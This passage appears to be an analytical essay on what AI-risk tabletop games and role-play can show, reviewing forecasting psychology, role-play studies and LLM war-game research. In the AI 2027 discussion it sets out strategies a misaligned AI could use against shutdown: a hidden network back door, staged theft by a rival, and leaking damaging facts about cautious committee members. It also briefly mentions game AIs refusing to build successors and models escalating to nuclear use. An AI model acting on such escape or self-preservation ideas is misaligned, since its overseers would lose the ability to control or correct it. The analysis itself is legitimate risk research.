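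Players in an AI game spend hours imagining events. Someone who plays a misaligned AI works out how it would deceive its developers, and may later think such deception is more likely, even if the game contained no evidence about it.

However, people don't always respond this way to events they would rather avoid. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, asked students to choose an assignment due within three weeks and write a best-case, worst-case or realistic account of how they would finish it. The worst-case accounts included almost six problems on average, and the realistic ones fewer than one. Yet all three groups predicted much the same finishing time, and most students were too optimistic. Nobody expected to miss the deadline, but 20 per cent did. The students had rated their own worst cases as implausible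 and apparently ignored them.

In a later experiment, people did take pessimistic scenarios into account when they predicted how long somebody else would take. Newby-Clark and colleagues therefore think that people ignore such scenarios about their own work partly because they want to. Similarly, an executive might dismiss a game in which their own company loses control of its AI, while an official with no connection to the company takes it seriously. The average change in players' views would hide this difference.

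### How detail makes a story convincing

The probability of two events both happening can never be higher than the probability of either one. Suppose a forecaster in 1982 considers 1,000 equally likely versions of the following year. The United States and the Soviet Union break off diplomatic relations in ten of them, and in four of those ten the Soviet Union has also invaded Poland. The chance of a break is 1 per cent, and the chance of both an invasion and a break is 0.4 per cent. The chance of both would rise to 1 per cent if every break came with an invasion, but it could go no higher, because any version with both events is already among the ten.

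Tversky and Kahneman found in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that people's estimates often break this rule. They put questions like this one to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, and to 245 students. Half of each group estimated the probability of an outcome, and the other half estimated the probability of that outcome together with a possible cause.

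| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

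The figures are geometric means, which give less weight to a few very high answers than ordinary averages do. The forecasters rated an invasion followed by a break as more than three times as likely as a break for any reason, including an invasion.

A causal link between the two events seems to produce much of the error. In another question, 115 students read about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of men. They had to say whether he was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second answer cannot be right, but 58 per cent chose it. When the question instead paired Mr F.'s heart attack with an unrelated Mr G. being over 55, only 29 per cent of a new group made the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally consider how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this high probability raises their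 estimate of the chance that both will happen.

*Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, answers the possible objection that people read "a break" as "a break without an invasion". It points out that this can't explain the forecasters' answers, because each forecaster saw only one of the two statements. But because the groups were separate, a more charitable interpretation is also possible. Forecasters who saw only the first statement may not have thought of Poland, while the story in the second statement may have reminded others of it and so improved their estimate. In that case, the error was the first group's low estimate. This interpretation doesn't work for Mr F., since the students saw both statements together.

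Tversky and Kahneman accept that a scenario can stimulate the imagination and can show that an outcome is feasible. They warn against using scenarios as the main way to estimate a probability, because each added plausible detail makes the story more coherent but less likely.

As an invented example, suppose China has a 70 per cent chance of stealing a leading American model. If it does, the model has a 60 per cent chance of being misaligned, and in that case its developers have a 60 per cent chance of continuing to use it. The chance that all three happen is about 25 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). If the story also includes a leaked memo, a narrow committee vote and a sham treaty, each 80 per cent likely given what came before, its probability falls to about 13 per cent, although most readers would find the longer story more convincing.

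However, a storyline's low probability is no reason to dismiss its ending, because other storylines may lead to the same outcome. Tversky and Kahneman note that people tend to underestimate the probability of outcomes that can happen in many ways, each unlikely, such as the failure of a careful plan. If a plan for controlling an AI has ten steps and each works 95 per cent of the time, the plan fails about 40 per cent of the time. A group that plays through the plan once and sees it succeed could easily miss this risk.

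Organisers can reduce the error by asking for counts rather than percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in the health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65 per cent gave the second group the higher figure. Far fewer people make this mistake when they estimate numbers of people. In a debrief, the facilitator could therefore ask players to picture 100 possible futures and estimate how many include an AI takeover, then how many of those resemble the game they have just played.

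### When experts' probabilities add up to 158 per cent

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent about two decades recording political experts' predictions, tested scenario exercises on some of those experts. In his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking them to imagine various ways in which Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop. According to a summary on the economics website Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes in Canada added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise, as they should when exactly one outcome will happen. Afterwards they added up to 158 per cent on average.

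Each outcome seemed more likely once the experts had thought about it closely, and they did not lower their estimates for the others to compensate. Dividing every figure by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100, but it would not undo the effect of the exercise. As an invented example, suppose an expert began with 60 per cent for no change, 25 for Quebec leaving peacefully and 15 for a wider break-up, and ended with 68, 50 and 40. Dividing by 1.58 gives 43, 32 and 25, so the expert's estimate of the chance of change has risen from 40 to 57 per cent, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

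Real experts did something similar. In a review of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte reports that the effect was larger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed as they were, and that more detail made it worse. When Tetlock pointed out the faulty totals, "hedgehogs", his name for people who explain most events with one big theory, tended to correct them by returning to their original probabilities. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own, tended to move towards the proportions they had arrived at during the exercise.

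Foxes were better forecasters in most of Tetlock's research, but scenario exercises affected them more. Foxes working on their own subject were the most susceptible. They could think of many ways for Canada to break up and were willing to take each one seriously, whereas hedgehogs rejected scenarios that didn't fit their theory. People who play AI games for pleasure or professional interest are probably more like foxes, since a hedgehog who is sure that AI is overrated has little reason to play one.

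The exercises also seem to have made forecasts less accurate, because experts raised the probability of events that did not happen. LeCompte describes the evidence for this as limited, and the result also depends on which events Tetlock asked about. Canada stayed together, so raising the probability of its break-up could only worsen a forecaster's score. The same exercise might have improved scores in a field where unexpected events happen more often, which may be true of AI.

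The problem with totals exists whatever eventually happens, and it also affects judgments about the past. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics think about ways history might have gone differently. Many surprised themselves when they followed up a particular what-if, which suggests that such exercises can make people less attached to a fixed theory. But the more effort they put into exploring alternative worlds, the greater the risk that they gave too much probability to too many of them.

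It may be possible to keep the benefit and avoid much of the harm. In a later forecasting tournament, some participants received less than an hour's training a year in how to develop scenarios. According to Collins, in *Better forecasting*, they learned to identify what drives events, question their assumptions, consider best and worst cases, and check that their probabilities for all the options added up to 100 per cent. Others learned probabilistic reasoning instead. Training people to avoid biases seldom has much effect on their decisions, but Collins considers the tournament's training a rare exception. An AI game could include the same check by asking players for the probability of every possible outcome, not just a catastrophe, and requiring the total to be 100 per cent.

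### Several contrasting scenarios

Companies and governments that use scenario planning normally prepare three or four futures, partly to stop planners from relying on one. Paul Schoemaker tested this in 1993 by looking at people's confidence ranges, such as a manager being 90 per cent sure that next year's market share will be between 20 and 30 per cent. People usually make these ranges too narrow. After working with scenarios, Schoemaker's business students widened their ranges for quantities such as profit margin and market share. He thinks scenarios counter one bias with another, because a detailed story seems more likely than it should and so makes people take seriously a future they would otherwise have ignored.

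Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite in 1996. Psychology students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a comparison group that had read none. The forecasts covered topics such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population five decades ahead.

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest two possible reasons for the disagreement. Schoemaker had no comparison group, and his students were probably more familiar with their subject. Reviewing this research, Newby-Clark and colleagues noticed another difference: participants had written the contrasting scenarios themselves in the studies where confidence fell, while researchers had supplied them in the studies where it rose. Perhaps people find their own alternatives more plausible, or a professional-looking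 set of four futures seems to cover all the possibilities.

A tabletop exercise falls between the two, since the organisers write the opening and the players make up the rest. If the effect depends on who writes the scenario, free-form games should make players less certain than scripted ones such as RAND's Day After exercises, but nobody has tested this.

Wider ranges are useful only if the old ones were too narrow, and they don't make the central forecast any better. According to the same review, few studies measured accuracy, and their results were mixed. Thinking about alternative scenarios made predictions more accurate in one study, less accurate in another, and no different in two more, including Schoemaker's. The improvement in the first study may not have come from the scenarios, because participants also had to think about how long similar tasks had taken them in the past.

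Most of these participants were students, whereas Phadnis and colleagues studied professionals. They ran three one-day workshops at American transport agencies, which wanted advice on investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The agencies invited experts, including owners of haulage firms, transport executives and government planners. Before seeing any scenario, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were.

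The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one of three or four futures, keeping the mix of professions similar across groups. In the morning, each group watched a video about its future and discussed what the region would need. The experts judged the investments by distributing 100 points among them, using poker chips, and vetoing up to three they thought would be wasteful. They then answered the original questions again. In the afternoon, all the groups met, watched one another's videos, compared their votes and looked for investments that would be useful in most futures. At the end, the experts answered the questions a third time.

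Many experts in the first two workshops changed their advice, but their average confidence stayed about the same. In the second workshop, 70 per cent of the judgements differed between the first and last questionnaires, while average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 is certainty.

The morning sessions had a clearer effect. When experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its assigned future, they became more favourable 63 per cent of the time. When the group had found the investment wasteful, they became less favourable 69 per cent of the time. Both figures would have been close to 50 per cent if the changes had been unrelated to the scenario. Spending a morning in an assigned future was apparently enough to affect the experts' advice, even though the questionnaire asked what the agency should do in reality and nobody had told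 them that their future was the most probable one.

Experts who had been completely certain beforehand were harder to influence. They changed about 36 per cent of their judgements in the morning, compared with roughly 70 per cent among everyone else.

The experts whose opinions the researchers measured also voted on which investments counted as useful, so an expert who came to like a rail line for an unrelated reason could have contributed to both figures. The study also had no comparison group that spent the day discussing transport without scenarios.

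In the third workshop, 27 experts chose among four ways to invest. The least flexible was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for a type of infrastructure and decide on projects later. After seeing several possible futures, the experts chose more flexible options than they had before the workshop, which is a reasonable response to uncertainty. The least flexible option's share of choices fell from 65 to 50 per cent, while the second most flexible option's share rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

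Most AI games resemble the morning of these workshops, because everyone experiences only one future, usually one with a fast takeoff and a close race. If the players respond as the transport experts did, they will leave more supportive of policies that suit that future, such as rapid government control of the leading company, whether or not that future has become any more likely.

An organiser with 36 players and a full day could follow the workshop's whole design. The players would answer a questionnaire and then be split at random into three equal groups, one playing a fast takeoff, one a slow takeoff, and one a future in which AI progress stalls. In the afternoon, the groups would tell one another what happened and look for measures that would have helped in all three games. Better ways for governments to check companies' technical claims might well help in all three, while an emergency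 takeover of the companies might help only in the fast takeoff. Comparing the groups at midday would show how much one storyline influences its players, and the final questionnaire would show whether hearing about the others reduces that influence. Phadnis and colleagues don't report whether it did in their workshop.

### Role-play as teaching

The evidence is more favourable when the purpose is to teach. *Combining Role-Play with Interactive Simulation to Motivate Informed Climate Action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) is one of the largest studies of a negotiation game. In the game, World Climate, players represent countries or groups of countries at United Nations climate talks and offer to cut their emissions. A facilitator enters the offers into a computer model called C-ROADS, which shows how much the world would warm. The first offers usually fall far short of the goal,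 so the delegations negotiate again.

More than 2,000 players, in 39 sessions across eight countries, answered the same questions before and after playing. Afterwards they knew more about the causes and effects of climate change, felt more urgency and more hope, and were more eager to learn and do more. The gains were just as large among Americans who oppose government regulation of free markets, a view that often goes with doubts about climate change.

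Players who gained a stronger sense of urgency also tended to become more willing to act, but players who gained more knowledge did not. For anyone hoping to use an AI game in the same way, this suggests that a game can motivate people where facts alone do not, but that the motivation may have little to do with how much they have understood. The researchers compared players only with their earlier selves, and players who say they intend to act may not do so.

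World Climate also gives players more reliable feedback than any current AI game can. C-ROADS is based on climate science that researchers have checked against decades of measurements, so players are right when they conclude from it that small emissions cuts will not stop the warming. In an AI game, the equivalent feedback comes from a facilitator's judgement or a designer's forecast.

Before-and-after studies can't show whether a game teaches better than an ordinary lesson. In 2013, Wouters, van Nimwegen and colleagues combined 39 studies that compared educational computer games with conventional teaching. Players scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on tests, so the average player did better than about 61 per cent of people taught conventionally. The advantage was slightly larger, 0.36, on tests taken some time later. Games were not reliably more motivating than lessons. Games worked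 better when players had several sessions, played in groups and also received other teaching.

Tabletop exercises are played in groups but usually in only one session, and a computer game differs in many ways from a conversation around a table. If an AI game still had an effect of 0.29, a trial comparing it with reading and discussion would need nearly 190 people in each arm instead of 64, before adjusting for group play.

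Emergency planners have used tabletop exercises for much longer than AI researchers. A 2017 review by Skryabina and colleagues found that health emergency exercises generally improved participants' knowledge and confidence and helped organisations find gaps in their plans. Confidence alone is a doubtful benefit, since a hospital team can feel ready for a flood and still be unprepared. But much of what these exercises teach is factual, such as who can order an evacuation or where the spare generators are, so an organisation can check whether its staff remember it.

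AI games are probably most reliable at teaching similar content, such as which agency could order a data centre to shut down or what a thief can do with a stolen model's weights. A quiz before and after the session would measure this learning, but not whether a player's new estimate of the chance of war or an AI takeover is better than the old one. Studies of scenario exercises so far give no consistent reason to expect these estimates to improve.

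## Whether a game's outcome is evidence about the real world

Players can draw conclusions from the same game that need very different evidence. Suppose that in one session the United States and China agree to pause AI development, and China carries on in a secret data centre. One player might conclude that a government could cheat this way, another that China probably would, and a third that inspectors with the right to enter any large building would have prevented it.

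A single game can show that cheating is possible, as long as each step would also be possible in the real world. The player representing China supplies the motive, but the facilitator decides whether China has enough spare chips and can hide the electricity they use, so somebody has to check those rulings against what engineers know. If the rulings are realistic, the scenario is useful even if it never happens in another game, just as it would be if a novelist had thought of it.

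To show that cheating is likely, organisers need many games, players who choose roughly as real leaders would, and realistic odds for contested actions. Each requirement would matter less if similar games had a good record of predicting real decisions.

Supporting the claim that inspections would work requires all of this, plus a comparison of games with and without inspectors and a reliable estimate of how often inspectors find what they are looking for. If the facilitator decides that they find a hidden data centre 80 per cent of the time, about 80 per cent of the secret projects in the game will fail, whatever the real detection rate in China would be.

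### Students who out-predicted game theorists

The best evidence that role-play can predict decisions comes from Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) described six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise and listed the possible decisions in each. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, received the descriptions by email and picked the decision they thought most likely. A second set of participants, mostly students, picked one using their ordinary judgement. A third set, also mostly students, acted out the conflicts in groups, and Green counted each group's decision as its forecast.

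In one conflict, nurses had gone on strike because management offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given intensive-care nurses and junior doctors. Each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. The players read their own role and then a description of the dispute. If the two sides had not agreed after half an hour, they had to accept the mediator's help. The outcome matched the real one in 18 of 22 groups.

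Across the six conflicts, the role-players were right 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent, and the people using ordinary judgement 28 per cent, which was about the same as guessing. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, pointed out that one case involved no interaction between opponents, because the conflict was between a drug company's board and consumers who were not in the room. Without that case, the game theorists did no better than chance. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three more conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict.

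| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists protest over government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players and owners divide revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
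| A steel company considers an expensive new plant | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria quarrel over the Euphrates in 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The role-players predicted decisions more accurately than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. The role-playing groups' most common decision matched the real one in seven conflicts, and the game theorists' most common choice did so in three. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how accurate they expected each method to be. The median guess was higher for game theorists, at 50 per cent, than for inexperienced role-players, at 40 per cent.

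Experience didn't help the game theorists forecast more accurately, and other experts did no better. Green found in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* that 106 forecasts by experts using unaided judgement were little more accurate than those of novices.

Imagining the other side's point of view doesn't seem to be enough either. *Role Thinking* describes an experiment in which students and naval postgraduates thought about how each party would see the situation before making forecasts about nine conflicts. The students were right 33 per cent of the time and the naval postgraduates 31 per cent. When groups acted out the same conflicts, 60 per cent of their decisions were right, so the interaction apparently produces most of the benefit. A plausible reason, given in *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001), is that people find it hard to work out a long series of moves and replies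 in their heads. Players don't have to do this, because another player makes the next move.

### What the critics said

Eight conflicts is a small sample, and Green chose ones he could find information about, so they may have been unusually hard for game theorists. To test this, he compared the four conflicts that game theorists found easiest with the four they found hardest. Role-play reduced the number of errors by almost the same proportion in both groups, 49 per cent and 45 per cent.

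Both researchers also expected role-play to do well, and Armstrong said it would be useful for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work. The game theorists do not seem to have built formal models, so the studies tested their expertise rather than the theory. Another critic argued that role-play depends on game theory, because whoever writes the roles has to understand which parties and options matter.

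The list of possible decisions is a more serious problem for applying these results to AI. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote the list after the conflict was over. The players chose among three to six options that included the right answer, and their descriptions were prepared by people who could know which details had mattered. Nobody can write such a list for an AI takeoff. Even with these advantages, individual groups were wrong 38 per cent of the time.

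### From a nurses' strike to an AI race

Armstrong recommends role-play for conflicts in which two parties respond to a large change, since experts have little experience of such changes to draw on. An AI race involves both conflict and a large change. He also thinks, based on the little evidence available, that players need not closely resemble the people they represent, so a researcher may be able to play a president well enough.

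But an AI race has far more than two parties. Armstrong's example of a role-play with many parties is the mock convention at Washington and Lee University, where students representing the American states try to predict a presidential nominee. They chose the right candidate 13 times out of 18 between 1908 and 1984. In the 12 contests that also had opinion polls, the role-play was no more accurate than the polls, as each was right eight times.

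Players in the studies also had to make only one decision, at the end of a session that usually took an hour or less. An AI race involves dozens of decisions, each depending on earlier ones. If six of them matter, and players get each one right 62 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they would get all six right in only about 6 per cent of games (0.62⁶). Guessing would get all six right in about 0.05 per cent, so the players would know something useful about each decision but still nearly always get the overall story wrong.

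The most important difference is that the nurses and managers knew what they were bargaining over. The outcome of an AI race depends partly on facts that no negotiation can reveal, such as whether the best AI is misaligned and how soon it can improve itself. A group might predict every human decision correctly and still get the ending wrong because the opening dice roll gave the AI the wrong goals.

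An organiser who wants predictions would therefore do better to play one decision many times than a whole takeoff once. For example, players could decide how Beijing responds when Washington offers a pause with mutual inspections. Beijing might accept, make a counteroffer, stall or refuse. Armstrong advises running about ten sessions, half with one description of the situation and half with another written independently. He would also ask some players to act as they would in that position and others to imitate the real leader. If the results depend on the description or the instructions, they deserve less confidence.

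Role-playing exercises can be useful even when they get the most likely outcome wrong. Armstrong and a colleague studied a negotiation between a publisher and the institute that produced a forecasting journal. Ordinary judgement gave a 12 per cent chance that the contract would be cancelled, and role-play gave 42 per cent. Agreement was the more likely outcome under both methods, but the parties cancelled, and only the role-play had given a strong reason to prepare for this.

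### Powers that the designers assign

Facilitators set the odds of contested actions, so the number of successful thefts in 100 games mostly reflects their opinion of how likely Chinese spying is to succeed. A writer on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog warns that people can steer a war game to the result they want by giving some variables too much weight or by refusing to let players question a planning assumption. Their own biases can also lead them to do this without noticing.

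A good facilitator's opinion is worth having, but researchers could get it more easily by asking for it than by running a game. A game also shows how players react to a theft, for instance by hiding it from an ally or by striking back. Two facilitators who disagree about Chinese spying could each run the same game several times. If players conceal thefts under both of them, the concealment probably doesn't depend on either facilitator's views.

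The problem is worse for superintelligence, because nobody has experience with the abilities the facilitator grants to the person playing the AI. Superhuman persuasion, which mattered so much in "Optimal China" and in Mowshowitz's game, was an assumption of this kind.

Adler points out that a real superintelligence would plan better than he did. That applies to a player's plans, but not to abilities the facilitator has granted. If a player succeeds because the facilitator ruled that the chief of staff believed a lie, that success is not evidence that anyone would believe it in reality.

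To test whether an AI could win through persuasion, organisers could have its player persuade the others in ordinary conversation, without help from rulings. A win would be evidence that an AI could do it, since the player would have needed only human persuasiveness, but a loss would mean little because a better persuader might have won.

### Strategies that nobody at the table thought of

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop crisis games during the Cold War, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. This is a reason for a single analyst to play games, since an opponent may do something the analyst had missed. Green quotes Schelling's 1961 argument that no straightforward analysis can map all the possible routes and outcomes of a complicated crisis, and that games can bring out some of them.

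But a strategy that occurs to none of the 12 players will not appear in their game, and they will not notice that it is missing. This matters most for the player representing the AI, because the AI is supposed to think of strategies that people don't.

An online discussion of *AI 2027* shows how this can affect a scenario. A reader asked why Agent-4, the story's misaligned AI, does nothing once its developers begin to catch it. Agent-4 knows the techniques for detecting misalignment and defends the company's network, so it should see the investigation coming. Yet it lets the company lock the memory its copies share.

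One of the scenario's authors replied that this was a good objection and that the team had considered it before. Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at company politics. The committee might decide without Agent-4 seeing, and act before it could respond. Agent-4 could have tried to break out earlier, but that would have been very risky.

The reader answered that doing nothing was risky too, and proposed three safer strategies. Agent-4 could hide a back door in the company's network so it could escape even after a shutdown. It could let a competitor steal it and make the theft look like an ordinary security failure. Or it could influence the committee, for example by leaking damaging facts about members who favoured caution.

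The author wrote that "none of this happened in our wargames", perhaps because the players lacked imagination. The author found all three strategies plausible but doubted that the first two were safe, and thought the third might simply make the slowdown ending less likely. The author also called the objection the best the team had received so far.

The absence of a strategy from the games is weak evidence that a real AI wouldn't use it. Suppose a real superintelligence would certainly think of the back door, but a human playing the AI would think of it in only one game out of 20. The chance that it never appears in 25 games is then 28 per cent (0.95²⁵). Many of those games probably never reached a point where humans had caught the AI and were about to shut it down. If only eight did, the chance rises to 66 per cent. At least one of the reader's ideas, letting a rival steal the AI, also appears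 in the alternative scenario with two close American rivals.

### A scenario and its own games

*AI 2027* drew on its authors' games, and the scenario now influences how people play them. A player who has read it and makes the AI deceive its safety team may be imitating the scenario's Agent-4. Agreement between the games and the scenario therefore shouldn't count as two separate pieces of evidence.

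Statisticians may use one set of observations to form a hypothesis, but they need a fresh set to test it. Similarly, the authors could reasonably use the early games to come up with a story. Testing that story would require players who had never read it, a briefing by an organiser with different expectations, and facilitators who didn't know which ending the authors thought more likely.

Players still surprise the designers, as they did with the AIs that refused to build their own successors, so the evidence isn't completely circular. A result that contradicts the scenario is more informative than one that repeats it, because the opening, the pace and the players' reading all favored the scenario's outcome. Intelligence Rising is also a partly independent check because it predates the scenario, although its designers come from an overlapping group of people who worry about AI risk.

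### The Vietnam game that Washington ignored

Players in a war game can correctly predict that a plan will fail without changing the real decision. In September 1964, senior American officers and officials played Sigma II, a Pentagon war game about Vietnam. Armstrong summarises the journalist David Halberstam's account, in which high-ranking officers used role-play to test a plan to bomb North Vietnam and found that limited bombing would not achieve American aims. They also found that unlimited bombing had some military advantages, but that not bombing at all would be better than either. President Johnson and his advisers chose limited bombing, which began in earnest in March 1965 and failed.

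The failure confirmed only part of the result. The officers had concluded that the United States would do better without bombing North Vietnam, but it did bomb, so nobody knows whether they were right. A policy comparison from a game is harder to check than a prediction, because only one of the policies is tried in the real world.

People also remember Sigma II because it was right. Curry (2020), in *Professional wargaming*, reviewed a sample of declassified games, from the British War Office's rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine, and found major errors in many of them. He still considers such games invaluable, but an official who followed the advice of every war game would often have made mistakes. In 1964, nobody could be sure whether Sigma II would turn out to be right.

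Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had a similar experience. In 1999, the government was about to split up the rest of the state generating monopoly, and the company wanted to know how its new competitors would behave. Its executives played the rival managers in a series of trading simulations, but they ignored the results because these differed so much from what they believed. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost."

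In both cases, leaders dismissed the result because it contradicted their beliefs. Games are most useful when their results contradict what leaders believe, but strong beliefs can also be correct. In an invented example, a government is confident about 100 policies, of which 70 would succeed and 30 would fail. Games produce warnings about 24 of the 30 bad policies and 28 of the 70 good ones. After a warning, the chance that a policy would succeed falls from 70 per cent to 54 per cent (28 out of 52). The government should look for more evidence and prepare for failure, but one warning isn't enough to show that the policy is wrong.

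### Language models as players

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that language models would let planners run many more simulations than they could with people. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, built a system called Snow Globe in which models can play the roles, decide what happens and analyse the result. It finished one example, a tabletop exercise about an AI incident, in less than a minute on an ordinary graphics card. A small group of people may need 20 minutes or more for the same exercise.

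Their other example is a crisis between two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, over a disputed province. The researchers told each model either to avoid war at all costs (a dove) or to pursue its country's aims even if that meant war (a hawk). They ran each combination 20 times. Armed conflict broke out once when both leaders were doves, four times when only Crimsonia's leader was a hawk, and 14 times when both were hawks.

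Hogan and Brennen warn against putting much trust in the raw probabilities. If an organiser runs an AI race game 400 times and half the games end in war, the margin of error is only about five percentage points. But that margin applies only to the same model with the same instructions. With a different model, 20 or 80 per cent of games might end in war.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and others, compared models with human experts in a war game about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the others they differed systematically, in ways that depended on the model. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among players or asked directly for the team's decision. In the simulated discussions, the players hardly interacted, which is worrying because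 interaction seems to be what made Green's role-players accurate.

The models also did not account for the players' backgrounds. Hogan and Brennen thought their hawks and doves showed that models could do better, but they had told the hawks outright that war was acceptable. A model given only the players' careers has a harder task, because it must infer how a former general and a former diplomat would differ.

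Work from 2026 gives more reasons for caution. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research showing that models change their decisions when somebody rewords a crisis prompt or runs it again. Models also tended to favour Western countries and disfavour Russia in an evaluation built on United Nations Security Council records. A model that represents Beijing may therefore have the same problem as the mostly Western players of Intelligence Rising. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) tested an AI opponent in a game about a NATO crisis in the Arctic, and notes that researchers have studied AI opponents far less than AI that helps people make decisions.

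The biggest recent dispute is about whether models are too willing to use nuclear weapons. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) had leading models guide two fictional nuclear powers through a series of crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the simulations, and Payne called the results sobering. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the models' training texts, which contain a great deal about coercion and deterrence but relatively little about de-escalation.

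League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest another explanation. They put two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, into a border crisis and let the models playing them set their own goals. The countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the countries avoided both war and demonstrations. Finally, the researchers gave Red the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the models began to use nuclear weapons.

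League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they acknowledge that these runs can't show which explanation is right. Their game also differed from Payne's in that their models could propose any action, while his chose from a menu. The obvious experiment would test four versions, with and without an assigned goal and with and without a menu. Running each version 100 times would mean 400 games, which a single machine could finish in 17 days even if each game took an hour. With 12 people playing for four hours a game, the same experiment would take 19,200 player hours.

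If assigned goals turn out to cause the escalation, this would matter for games with human players too. Intelligence Rising gives its teams victory conditions, and losing teams often attack. Organisers could use software to compare versions with and without victory conditions in an afternoon, then repeat the most interesting comparison with people.

Language models that get better at strategy could make good advisers without becoming better stand-ins for politicians. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shall We Play a Game?* that models are quickly approaching human experts' ability to plan strategy and will one day surpass it. But a model that plans well may not act like a real president, who gets tired, trusts the wrong adviser and worries about the next election. When the American military first tried replacing human players with computer models, play became more "rational"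 but also involved more use of nuclear weapons.

A language model may be best suited to playing the AI. Organisers could then see how a system trained by a real company responds to a threat of shutdown instead of guessing, although today's model might be a poor guide to a superintelligence. But the training data for models trained since April 2025 probably includes *AI 2027* and much of the discussion about it. A model that plays a misaligned AI may therefore copy Agent-4 even more closely than a human would, and unlike a human, it may do so in all 400 games.

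Researchers could measure how well models predict people by repeating Green's experiment with unresolved disputes. Models and groups of students would separately act out the same strike, takeover bid and border quarrel. Green's original conflicts would be unsuitable because their outcomes have been in print for more than 20 years.
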